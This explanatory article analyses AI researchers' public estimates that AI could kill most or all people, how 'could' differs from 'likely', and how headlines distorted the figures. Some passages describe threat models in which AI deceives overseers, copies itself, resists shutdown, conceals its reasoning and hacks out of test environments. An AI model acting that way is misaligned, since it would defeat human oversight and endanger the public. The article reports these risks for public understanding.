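# Do AI researchers believe AI could kill most people, and how likely do they think it is?

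## What have AI researchers said about AI killing people?

Some people who develop artificial intelligence (AI) say it could kill every human being. Several give a probability, often around 10%, and some think it could happen within a few years. Researchers have said such things in public since at least 2023, but they reached a larger audience than ever before in September 2026, after a resignation at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic is one of the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI systems, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others.

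On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, first at OpenAI and then for roughly four months at Anthropic (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026). He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. In the same thread, partly reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear to him in private.

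Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (making it pursue what its developers and users intend) and was not clearly on track to have one.

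Coxon was describing other people's beliefs. He gave no probability and wrote "could", so he was not predicting that everyone would be dead by 2030. Hubinger used "we" when he vouched for that description, but his figure is a personal estimate and not a company forecast, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, which also noted that Anthropic had issued no corporate response to the resignation. Hubinger's estimate covers the period to 2036, while Coxon's post looks only to around 2030. Both men had future systems in mind. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, and Coxon told CNN that he feared the use of AI to make itself more intelligent more than anything the models could do at the time.

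Coxon's opening post passed 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A copy embedded in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) a week after the resignation shows 169 million. That post contains the resignation and the line about gambling with lives, but does not mention extinction. The later "kill us all" post had 24.1 million views in Zeteo's copy, and Hubinger's reply, which quoted it, had 40.2 million. Many readers therefore probably first saw the claim in Hubinger's reply, which attached a number to it. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for the post in which Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026. He finds that more senior people had already said most of what Coxon argued, and attributes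 much of the difference in views to timing, since by September most Americans already opposed having a data centre built near them.

### Colleagues who agreed

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a post he marked as personal that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and that this could happen in "the next few years". He didn't say how likely he thought it was. His claim is broader than Hubinger's because "similarly bad outcomes" could include some that leave people alive. Marks also wrote that concern generally rises with seniority, though this is an insider's impression and he gave no count to support it. To explain the worry, he wrote that developers can nudge an AI towards better behaviour but have no robust way to align it, and that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out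 of test environments and into real companies.

Other researchers mostly confirmed that their colleagues were worried, rather than endorsing a particular forecast. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, wrote that the sentiment was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something "that could kill everyone on the planet". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He did not know his own probabilities for literal extinction, but thought humanity would need a good deal of luck to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he and his colleagues were simply scared and that this was not elaborate marketing.

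Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, and called that "ridiculously high". Reuters described the video on 29 September in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Reuters did not report a timeframe for the estimate.

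Geoffrey Irving gives a much higher number, a chance of roughly 50% that superintelligent AI will kill all humans. Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, and previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute, according to the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He gave the estimate in an essay for TIME, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised on 3 October. He did not claim the number was precise, but used it to show that the most basic disputes about AI safety remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. The summary gives no time frame, and it is unclear whether Irving means 50% overall or 50% if someone builds superintelligence. If he means the latter, his figure is not directly comparable with Hubinger's. For example, someone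 who thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving and acting within ten years, and who shared Irving's 50% for that case, would put the chance of extinction by that route within the decade at 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

### Earlier warnings and the figures people quote

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for experts and public figures to sign. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. On its page for the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the center explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might open up discussion. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. The first names on the list are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer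 scientists whose research underlies modern AI. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too, which the mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls paradoxical. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone could sign it in good conscience whether they thought extinction was 1% or 90% likely.

People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean a person's own probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The numbers that circulate come from interviews and posts. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some speakers mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The same article reports estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, and 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.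 Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who runs AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI "could kill us all" (a belief he ascribes to AI's builders) | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
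| Samuel Marks | "Human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | "Next few years" | None given |
| Neel Nanda | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Superintelligent AI kills all humans | None reported | Roughly 50% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction; "catastrophe" in some reports | Thirty years in one report, none in others | 10–20%; 10% in September 2026 |
| Elon Musk | "Doom", not further defined | None reported | Around 20% |
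| Dario Amodei | A "catastrophic outcome"; things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 10–25%; 25% |

Journalists have reported Hinton's estimate in several forms. Lichtenberg reports that he puts the odds of AI-driven "catastrophe" at 10% to 20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives the same range for human extinction, without a time frame, and the commentator Andrew Doyle gives it for extinction within thirty years. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Hinton telling the BBC, the day after Coxon's resignation, that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". He may have lowered his own estimate, or he may only have been responding politely to Hubinger's. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

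Amodei's number has shifted less, but the outcome it refers to is vague in every version. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much less severe than mass death. Hubinger posted a figure of more than 10%. Within a day, Maxwell's headline gave it as 10%, and her opening sentence added a condition that wasn't in his post, "without proper safeguards". Two articles about a November lecture by Paul Christiano, a board member at OpenAI, reported different figures. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) used his estimate for takeover, while *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted "maybe 20 percent" for a wider set of harms that included collateral damage.

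### What the outcomes mean

Extinction means the death of every human being. Predicting it is a much stronger claim than predicting the death of most people, since a disaster that killed nine people in ten would leave some 800 million alive. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, but it need not kill anyone. Writers on AI risk use "disempowerment" to mean an outcome in which humanity survives but never regains control over its own future, and many of them consider it a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Marks's phrase "similarly bad outcomes" could include disempowerment.

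These definitions limit what anyone can infer from the table. Extinction would include the death of most people, so the chance of most people dying must be at least as high as the chance of extinction over the same period. Hubinger's figure therefore implies a chance of more than 10% that AI kills most people by 2036. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could happen with everyone still alive, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks it is that AI will kill most people. The same is true of Musk's 20% as long as nobody knows what he counts as doom.

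### How AI might cause mass death

People who give these warnings usually have two scenarios in mind. In one, humans use AI to help them kill. A capable system could make it easier to design a biological weapon or to cripple the power, water and communication networks that large populations depend on. Aligning the AI with its user's wishes would not prevent this harm, because the AI may be doing exactly what its user asks.

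In the other route, people lose control of the AI itself. An autonomous system with aims its developers did not intend could deceive its overseers, copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. Irving lists four skills that a superintelligent system would need in order to kill everyone: hacking, to move between computer systems; persuasion, to get people to act on its behalf; concealing its thoughts; and planning and coordinating among many AI agents. He says these are very close to abilities that companies deliberately train for. The AI might then kill people with the same weapons or attacks on infrastructure as in the case of misuse.

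Coxon, Hubinger and Wang all worry about recursive self-improvement, which could speed up this second route. In this process, an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which helps build the next. If each round goes faster than people can study its results, developers might build a superintelligence before they know how to align it, or before they notice that they have failed. Marks says the existing plan, "insofar as there is a plan", is to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment to align its successors better than people can align current models.

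### Meaning, belief and likelihood

Hubinger's short post raises three separate questions. The first is what he means, including which outcome he has in mind, over which period, and how strong a claim he is making with "could". The second is whether he and his colleagues believe it or say it to make their product sound powerful. The third is how likely AI is to kill everyone, or most people.

Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, which is some evidence that he means what he says, but far weaker evidence about what a future AI system will do. The huge audience for his post is not evidence of danger, since, as Lichtenberg points out, repetition can spread belief in a true warning as readily as in a false one. LeCun can think the scenario is remote without doubting that Hubinger is sincere.

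## How does saying AI could kill most people differ from saying it is likely?

Saying that AI could kill most people means there is some chance of it, while saying that it is likely means the chance is high, in ordinary use more than half. Almost everyone accepts that their house could burn down without thinking it likely. Hubinger wrote that AI "could" kill all humans and put the chance above 10%, which is not a prediction that it will. How informative "could" is depends on what kind of possibility the speaker means.

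### Four senses of "could"

Something is logically possible if describing it involves no contradiction, so a talking teapot is logically possible but a married bachelor is not. It is logically possible that AI kills most people, but the same is true of the events in almost every story, and nobody would issue a warning just because something is logically possible.

Physical possibility is narrower, because the laws of nature have to allow the event. No known law stops a machine from releasing an engineered virus or shutting down a power grid. Claims about ability are also claims about physical possibility. The United States could destroy dozens of foreign cities tonight, because it has the missiles, but hardly anyone expects it to. The subtitle of *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the OpenAI board member, mentions "AIs that can overthrow the government", which concerns what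 such systems would be able to do. Christiano gave a higher probability to such systems arriving than to an actual takeover.

In everyday warnings, "could" usually expresses epistemic possibility, meaning that nothing the speaker knows rules the event out. Whether something is possible in this sense therefore depends on who is speaking. If a woman tosses a coin and sees that it landed heads, a friend who hasn't seen it can still truthfully say that it could be tails. Even a mathematical falsehood can be possible in this sense. The thousandth decimal place of pi is 9 and could never have been anything else, but someone who has never looked it up may say that it could be 7, because they have no way to rule 7 out. Similarly, a person who says that AI could kill most people may only mean that nobody has shown them it can't.

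When a safety officer says that a ladder could slip, she means that the chance is large enough that somebody should act, given how bad a fall would be and how easy it is to tie the ladder down. A risk can be worth acting on without being likely. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk*, a text on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out four scenarios in which AI wipes out humankind. Its stated goal is not to convince readers that any of them is likely, "only that they are likely enough to take very seriously, given the stakes".

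Hubinger almost certainly meant a real risk, because people don't "earnestly" believe in bare logical possibilities, and he went on to warn that his company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. But even this stronger "could" doesn't imply a particular probability. One person may think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death and that this is worth acting on, while another may think the chance is 90%. Someone who only means that they can't rule it out might put it at one in 100,000. All three can honestly say "AI could kill most people."

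### A shared belief and a personal number

In his post, Hubinger writes that "we" believe AI *could* kill all humans, but the probability he gives is his own estimate. A colleague could share the belief and put the chance at half a percent or at 60%. Axios combined the two claims when it reported that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. The ten-year period comes from Hubinger's personal estimate, but Axios left out his number, and "non-zero" could describe a chance as small as one in a billion.

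Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a subjective probability, a number from 0% to 100% that measures how strongly a person expects something. One way to interpret such a number is to imagine drawing a ball from a bag of 100 balls, 10 of which are red. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability expects it exactly as strongly as drawing a red ball. Hubinger expects extinction by 2036 more strongly than that. His figure sets no upper limit, although someone who thought the chance was 80% would be unlikely to describe it as "more than 10%".

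The Next Web noted in its report on the post that subjective probabilities about unprecedented events are not measurements. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days can check whether it rained on about a hundred of them. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen at most once and no one would survive it.

Some critics think this is a reason to stop giving numbers. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that stating a probability implies expertise. He argues that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. He is right about the missing record, and listeners shouldn't trust Hubinger's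 figure as they would a weather forecast. But without numbers, the disagreement among researchers would be harder to see. A researcher who thinks the risk is one in a million and one who thinks it is one in three can both say that AI could kill most people. Giving numbers shows that they disagree and lets others ask why.

### What Christiano wrote in September

Paul Christiano heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, he published a statement saying he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. If that happens, he wrote, "most people could die".

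He expects people to lose control only if someone builds a superintelligence before alignment has improved enough. If they do lose control, he says only that most of them *could* die, which is a weaker claim than expecting them to. Quoting "most people could die" by itself leaves out both events that would have to come first.

Christiano also put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% for the coming year and 15% for the coming three, as Dellinger (2026) correctly reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*. These are not probabilities that most people die. He called them "all-things-considered" numbers, meaning that they already allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in time, or that developers or governments slow things down. He said he gave them to state his subjective beliefs and convey roughly how big he thinks the problem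 is, and that he had no model that produces precise or stable estimates.

Getting from loss of control to deaths takes a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another happens. Mathematicians write it with a vertical bar that stands for "given":

P(loss of control and mass death) = P(loss of control) × P(mass death | loss of control)

In his statement, Christiano puts the chance of loss of control at 15% over three years, but he doesn't estimate how likely loss of control is to cause mass death. The conditional probabilities in this table are invented to show how much the chance of mass death depends on them.

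| Loss of control within three years (Christiano) | Mass death given loss of control (invented) | Both |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 15% | 90% | 13.5% |

The results cover cases in which people lose control within three years and most of them die as a result, perhaps some time later. They leave out mass deaths from other causes, such as a group of people using AI to make a biological weapon.

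People disagree about whether the chance that an AI takeover would kill most people is closer to 30% or 90%. An AI might kill a great many people to seize effectively all power, or might kill them afterwards as a by-product, by covering the land with factories and power plants until nobody could live there. But keeping humans alive would take very little of the AI's resources, so even a weak preference for their survival might be enough for it to spare them.

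In 2023 Christiano guessed that there was a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one, which implies that roughly half of takeovers would kill most people. If he still thought so in 2026, his 15% for loss of control would correspond to about a 7.5% chance of mass death by that route, but his September statement didn't repeat the 2023 estimate. He also warned in 2023 that his answers could move between 33% and 66% from one day to the next without any new evidence.

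### What he added in November

In November Christiano lectured in Toronto and gave Patel a long interview, and his estimates there came with a variety of conditions.

| Occasion | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | Loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
| September statement | Loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
| November lecture | AI takeover | Three years | Developers build as fast as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |
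| November interview | AI takeover | One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November interview | AI takeover | One year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much | "Significantly more than" 10% |
| November interview | Superintelligence exists | One year | No slowdown | "Maybe" one in three |

Christiano's one-year estimate had probably risen since September, but it's unclear by how much. He told Patel that the danger had gone from hypothetical to "pretty severe" even over the next 6 to 12 months, and Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. But "more like 10% than 1%" gives only a rough size, and his earlier estimate of 4% might already fit it, since 10 is two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1.

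The conditions also limit how the figures can be combined. The one-in-three chance of superintelligence assumes that developers don't slow down, but the 10% chance of takeover doesn't. Dividing the 10% by the one-in-three therefore doesn't show that Christiano gives takeover a 30% chance once superintelligence exists. The coin-flip estimate assumes that companies race without restraint, and Christiano told his audience that OpenAI and its competitors would not go quite that fast.

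Christiano began his first lecture by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during such a transition, or soon afterwards if the planet became uninhabitable. Wells's subtitle includes "AI will probably kill most of us", which changes "many people" to "most of us" and drops the condition that a takeover happens first. Even if a takeover were certain to kill most people, the 50% chance of a takeover under unrestrained racing would make their deaths only 50% likely. A "high risk" can also be less likely than not. Most people would call a 15% chance of dying in an operation a high risk.

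Another remark from Toronto ranks AI accidents as the most likely cause of death for most of the audience, without implying that death by AI is probable. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member of the audience has a 25% chance of dying in an AI accident, 22% of dying of heart disease and 20% of dying of cancer, with the other 33% spread over many smaller causes. An AI accident is then the most likely cause, yet the chance of dying from something else is 75%. The ranking does imply a substantial risk, since an AI accident must be a more likely cause of death than heart disease or cancer. But it covers a whole lifetime, and Wilkins was wrong to report that AI accidents would become the most likely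 cause of death "in a matter of months".

### Shlegeris's 20%

Wilkins also quoted Christiano as giving a 20% chance that his listeners would be dead, enslaved or caught up in collateral damage within a year. That quote is from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Dellinger, whose article Wilkins cited for the lecture, had correctly credited it to him.

Shlegeris wrote that there was "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year, problems with misaligned AI would prevent "you from going about life normally". He gave several ways in which this might happen: "you are dead or enslaved", or you suffer from collateral damage, for instance because someone has released bioweapons or major wars have begun. The 20% is for all of these together. It would fit a person who expects death with 15% probability and the other harms with 5%, and equally a person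 who expects death with 2% and mostly fears a war that the reader survives. (Both splits are invented.)

His sentence is also about "you", an individual reader, who might die in a war that most of humanity survives. The figure still limits how likely he can think mass death is. If misaligned AI killed most people within a year, the survivors would hardly be going about life normally, so he can't consistently give that outcome more than about 20%, though he could give it far less.

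In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) puts Shlegeris's sentence next to Hubinger's and finds both strangely calm. He writes that anyone who believed in a "10-50% chance of human extinction next year" would be out of their mind with fear. Neither man has given such an estimate. Hubinger's covers extinction over a decade, and Shlegeris's covers a much wider set of harms over one year. Wennerberg combines Hubinger's outcome with Shlegeris's period, which produces a more alarming estimate than either. His question about their tone would still make sense with the right numbers.

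### Comparing figures over different periods

A probability without a forecast period is incomplete, because almost any danger becomes more likely the longer one waits. If the chance per year stays the same, there is a simple way to convert between periods. Let *p* be the probability over *T* years. The chance of getting through those *T* years safely is 1 − *p*. Getting through *t* years at the same constant rate has a chance of (1 − *p*) raised to the power *t*/*T*, so the probability that the event happens within *t* years is

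1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*T*)

Hubinger's 10% over ten years is equivalent to about 3% over three years (1 − 0.9^(3/10)). The next table shows the same conversion for the other figures.

| Estimate as given | Outcome | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, more than 10% in ten years | Extinction | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Christiano, 4% in one year | Loss of control | 4% | 12% | 34% |
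| Christiano, 15% in three years | Loss of control | 5% | 15% | 42% |
| Shlegeris, about 20% in one year | Death, enslavement or collateral harm | 20% | 49% | 89% |

Over three years, Hubinger's figure comes to about 3% for extinction, while Christiano's is 15% for loss of control. These estimates now cover the same period, but they are still for different outcomes. The two men could agree completely if they thought that about one in five losses of control would end in extinction.

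The ten-year column is much less trustworthy. Christiano's two estimates lead to different ten-year figures, 34% and 42%, so he can't have believed the rate was constant. A steady 4% a year adds up to 11.5% over three years, but he said 15%. His numbers fit together only if the risk is about 6% in each of the second and third years, provided nothing has happened before then. He evidently expected the danger to grow, at least for a while.

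The yearly risk might also shrink. Many people who worry about loss of control expect the danger to peak when AI first becomes able to improve itself without human help. If people have learned to align such systems by the end of that period, the later years could be fairly safe, and the ten-year risk might be only a little above the three-year risk of 15%.

A single probability can also reflect uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy and poses no risk, and a 50% chance that it is hard and the risk is 30% every three years. This person's three-year estimate is 15%, the same as Christiano's. Over ten years, the formula gives about 70% for the hard case, which halves to 35%, compared with 42% from applying it directly to the 15%. Over longer periods, the direct calculation approaches 100%, while this person's estimate never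 exceeds 50%.

Extending Shlegeris's one-year probability to ten years gives 89%, a figure he never gave and that doesn't follow from his estimate. We can infer only that his ten-year probability must be at least as high as his one-year probability.

### Three bad inferences

The most obvious mistake is to go from "possible" to "likely", and vivid scenarios encourage it. A detailed account of how AI might kill everyone can make every step seem plausible, but all the steps have to happen. If there are five, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have occurred, the chance of all five happening is about 3%. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by refuting one scenario and concluding that there is no danger. If there were ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the chance of catastrophe by at least one of them would be about 40%. Whether AI is likely to kill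 most people depends on probabilities like these, which saying that it "could" doesn't provide. Protesters from the group Stop AI carry posters that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". Wennerberg praises them for at least making the point clearly, but their point is different from Hubinger's.

It is just as wrong to assume that an unlikely disaster is negligible. Multiplying a disaster's probability by the number of people it would kill gives the expected number of deaths. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive gives 80 million expected deaths, while a 90% chance of killing a million people gives 900,000. By this measure, the unlikely disaster is almost ninety times as bad. Expected deaths are an average, not a forecast, since there is a 99% chance that the first disaster would kill nobody. But people use the same reasoning when they insure a house that will probably never burn down.

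A serious objection to this argument is that if only probability times deaths matters, tiny chances of enormous losses will dominate every decision. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people comes to eight expected deaths, which makes it worse than an accident that is certain to kill seven. If one also counts future generations who would never be born, the stakes can grow almost without limit. A stranger could then persuade anyone who reasons this way to hand over their savings by threatening a big enough catastrophe, however absurd the threat. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

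One reply is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and a large danger can be divided into many small ones that each fall below it. A more promising reply is to ask how much an action would change the probability of catastrophe. When that probability is very small, an action often might cause the catastrophe as easily as prevent it. If this is true of paying the stranger, there is no reason to pay. A policy that left the chance of extinction at 10% would prevent no expected deaths, but one that lowered it to 9% would prevent 80 million.

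The objection is strong against someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion and still wants it to override other concerns. It is much weaker against Hubinger or Christiano, whose figures are close to the one in six (17%) chance of dying in a game of Russian roulette. Refusing to take a risk that large doesn't require an unusual theory of value. What anyone should do about it also depends on what people would have to give up to reduce it, and on whether the figures are roughly right.

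The fact that nobody really knows the probability is not evidence that the risk is small, though some people find it reassuring. An engineer who can't work out how much weight a bridge will bear doesn't conclude that it is safe for lorries. Suppose someone finds two experts equally credible, and one puts the risk at 0.1% while the other puts it at 20%. That person's own probability should be the average, about 10%, and almost all of it comes from the higher estimate. To get a low number, they would need a reason to think the higher estimate is probably wrong.

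Ignorance doesn't justify a high number either. The chance isn't 50% just because AI will either kill everyone or not. Gold's complaint that no field has a record of predicting extinction from AI counts equally against confident estimates of 0.01% and 10%. In 2023, Christiano similarly had little sympathy for people who were sure that the risk was real and hard to fix, or for people who were sure that it wasn't.

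### Five questions to ask

Readers of a claim about AI and mass death can ask exactly what outcome it describes, what period it covers, what conditions it depends on, what probability it gives, if any, and who believes it.

Wilkins's headline, "OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be 'Dead or Enslaved' in One Year", does badly on this test. It gives the right period and omits no conditions, since Shlegeris attached none. But it attributes the warning to a board member who never said it. It also makes the outcome too narrow, because Shlegeris's sentence included people who are alive and free in the middle of a war, and it leaves out that he thought the chance was about one in five.

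Some people who say AI could kill most people don't say how likely they think it is. Coxon, for example, gave no probability. We can't infer from Hubinger's 10% what Coxon meant, or what anyone else at Anthropic means by saying that AI could kill us all.

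## What do the public and the press hear in such statements?

Hubinger's post included both a shared belief that "AI could kill all humans" and his personal estimate of ">10% within the next decade". Journalists had to fit both into a headline, and many changed the claim in doing so.

### How headlines changed the claim

Hubinger's number was the chance that AI will kill all humans, but news reports described it as the chance that AI "could" do so. CBS News ran its story as *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). A BBC report, which Slashdot excerpted in *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), opened similarly. Read literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is the chance that AI becomes able to. An AI might have that ability and never use it, so a very literal reader would conclude that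 the chance of extinction is lower than the chance in the headline.

Most readers probably skip over the extra "could", as they do when someone says there's a chance it could rain. Hubinger's wording also made the mistake easy to make, since the "it" in "I personally think it is >10%" refers to a sentence containing "could".

Fox Business kept closer to his meaning. Its article, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), dropped "could" and kept "over" and the decade. But it changed "I personally think it is" to "AI has", which makes an opinion sound a little like a machine's failure rate. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2022) reviews evidence that people use words like "certain" and "confident" mainly for what a person knows, and "chance" and "likely" more for things that depend on frequencies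 and random variation.

Maxwell's change from "more than 10%" to "10%" probably made little difference to the number readers took away. Teigen points out that when a speaker gives only a lower limit, listeners expect the true value to be close to it, because someone with a much higher value in mind would have named a higher limit. The condition she added, "without proper safeguards", matters more. Readers who assume the safeguards are coming can find that condition reassuring, but Hubinger's estimate already allowed for whatever safeguards he expected.

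Other outlets left out information. KFBK News Radio's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), gives no number and replaces the decade with "Soon", which could mean next year. Fortune (2026) narrowed the belief that Samuel Marks described. It quoted him as writing that developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction", but ended the quotation just before "(or similarly bad outcomes)".

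Some low-quality sites mixed up the speakers. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, credited Coxon with a figure that was Hubinger's and covered ten years, though the article itself gets the attribution right. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over the first four, so the headline also more than doubled the risk up to 2030. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) called Hubinger a former researcher, which left out the most striking fact about his post, that he still runs alignment research at the company he was describing.

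The computer scientist Cal Newport heard a threat instead, and titled his commentary *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger was making a forecast, and a threat requires an intention to carry it out. But a forecast of mass death can sound like a threat when it comes from someone who helps to build the technology that would cause it.

### What people understand by "could" and "possible"

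These readings vary so much partly because words like "could" have no agreed strength, even among professionals who use them every day. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he gave his own odds as about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

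They had all endorsed the same sentence, but they did not agree on the risk. Something similar may be true of the Anthropic employees included in Hubinger's "we".

Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible" for things whose odds they couldn't estimate at all, and he listed "could" as a synonym. For everything else he proposed five phrases, each with a numerical range. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. On that chart, an exactly 10% chance of extinction would be "almost certainly not", but the reaction to Hubinger's post does not suggest that people think of a 10% chance that way.

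In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who assigned each expression a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Wark counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of respondents answered within ten points of the most common answer. The table gives the analysts' answers for six of the expressions.

| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within ten points of it |
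|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

The 50% figure for "could" is easy to misread. When someone marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so an analyst who thought "possibly" covered everything from 10% to 90% was counted as answering 50%. Some of the 50% answers therefore mean "no idea". Others presumably mean an even chance, and anyone who understands "could" that way will think a person who says AI could kill everyone is giving it a 50% chance.

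Climate scientists have tried to solve the problem by defining their terms. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means at least 66%, "unlikely" means at most 33%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from these reports to members of the public in 24 countries and asked what probabilities they conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, for both likely and unlikely events. Printing the numbers next to the words helped. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) also found that numbers helped, in a study of 924 participants that used American intelligence agencies' definitions. Readers' interpretations matched the official ones 66% of the time when the numbers were in brackets after the phrase, and 32% of the time without them.

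Under the IPCC's definitions, an estimate below a third would mean Hubinger thinks it *unlikely* that AI will kill everyone within a decade. A headline saying so would have been accurate but badly misleading. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people applied "unlikely" and "improbable" mostly to outcomes that never occurred. In one experiment, participants saw "unlikely", "20% chance", or both, in either order. Those who saw "unlikely" alone or first tended to pick outcomes at the far end of the range or beyond it. When the number came first, answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. It was therefore better for Hubinger to give a number without an adjective.

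### Extreme outcomes that sound probable

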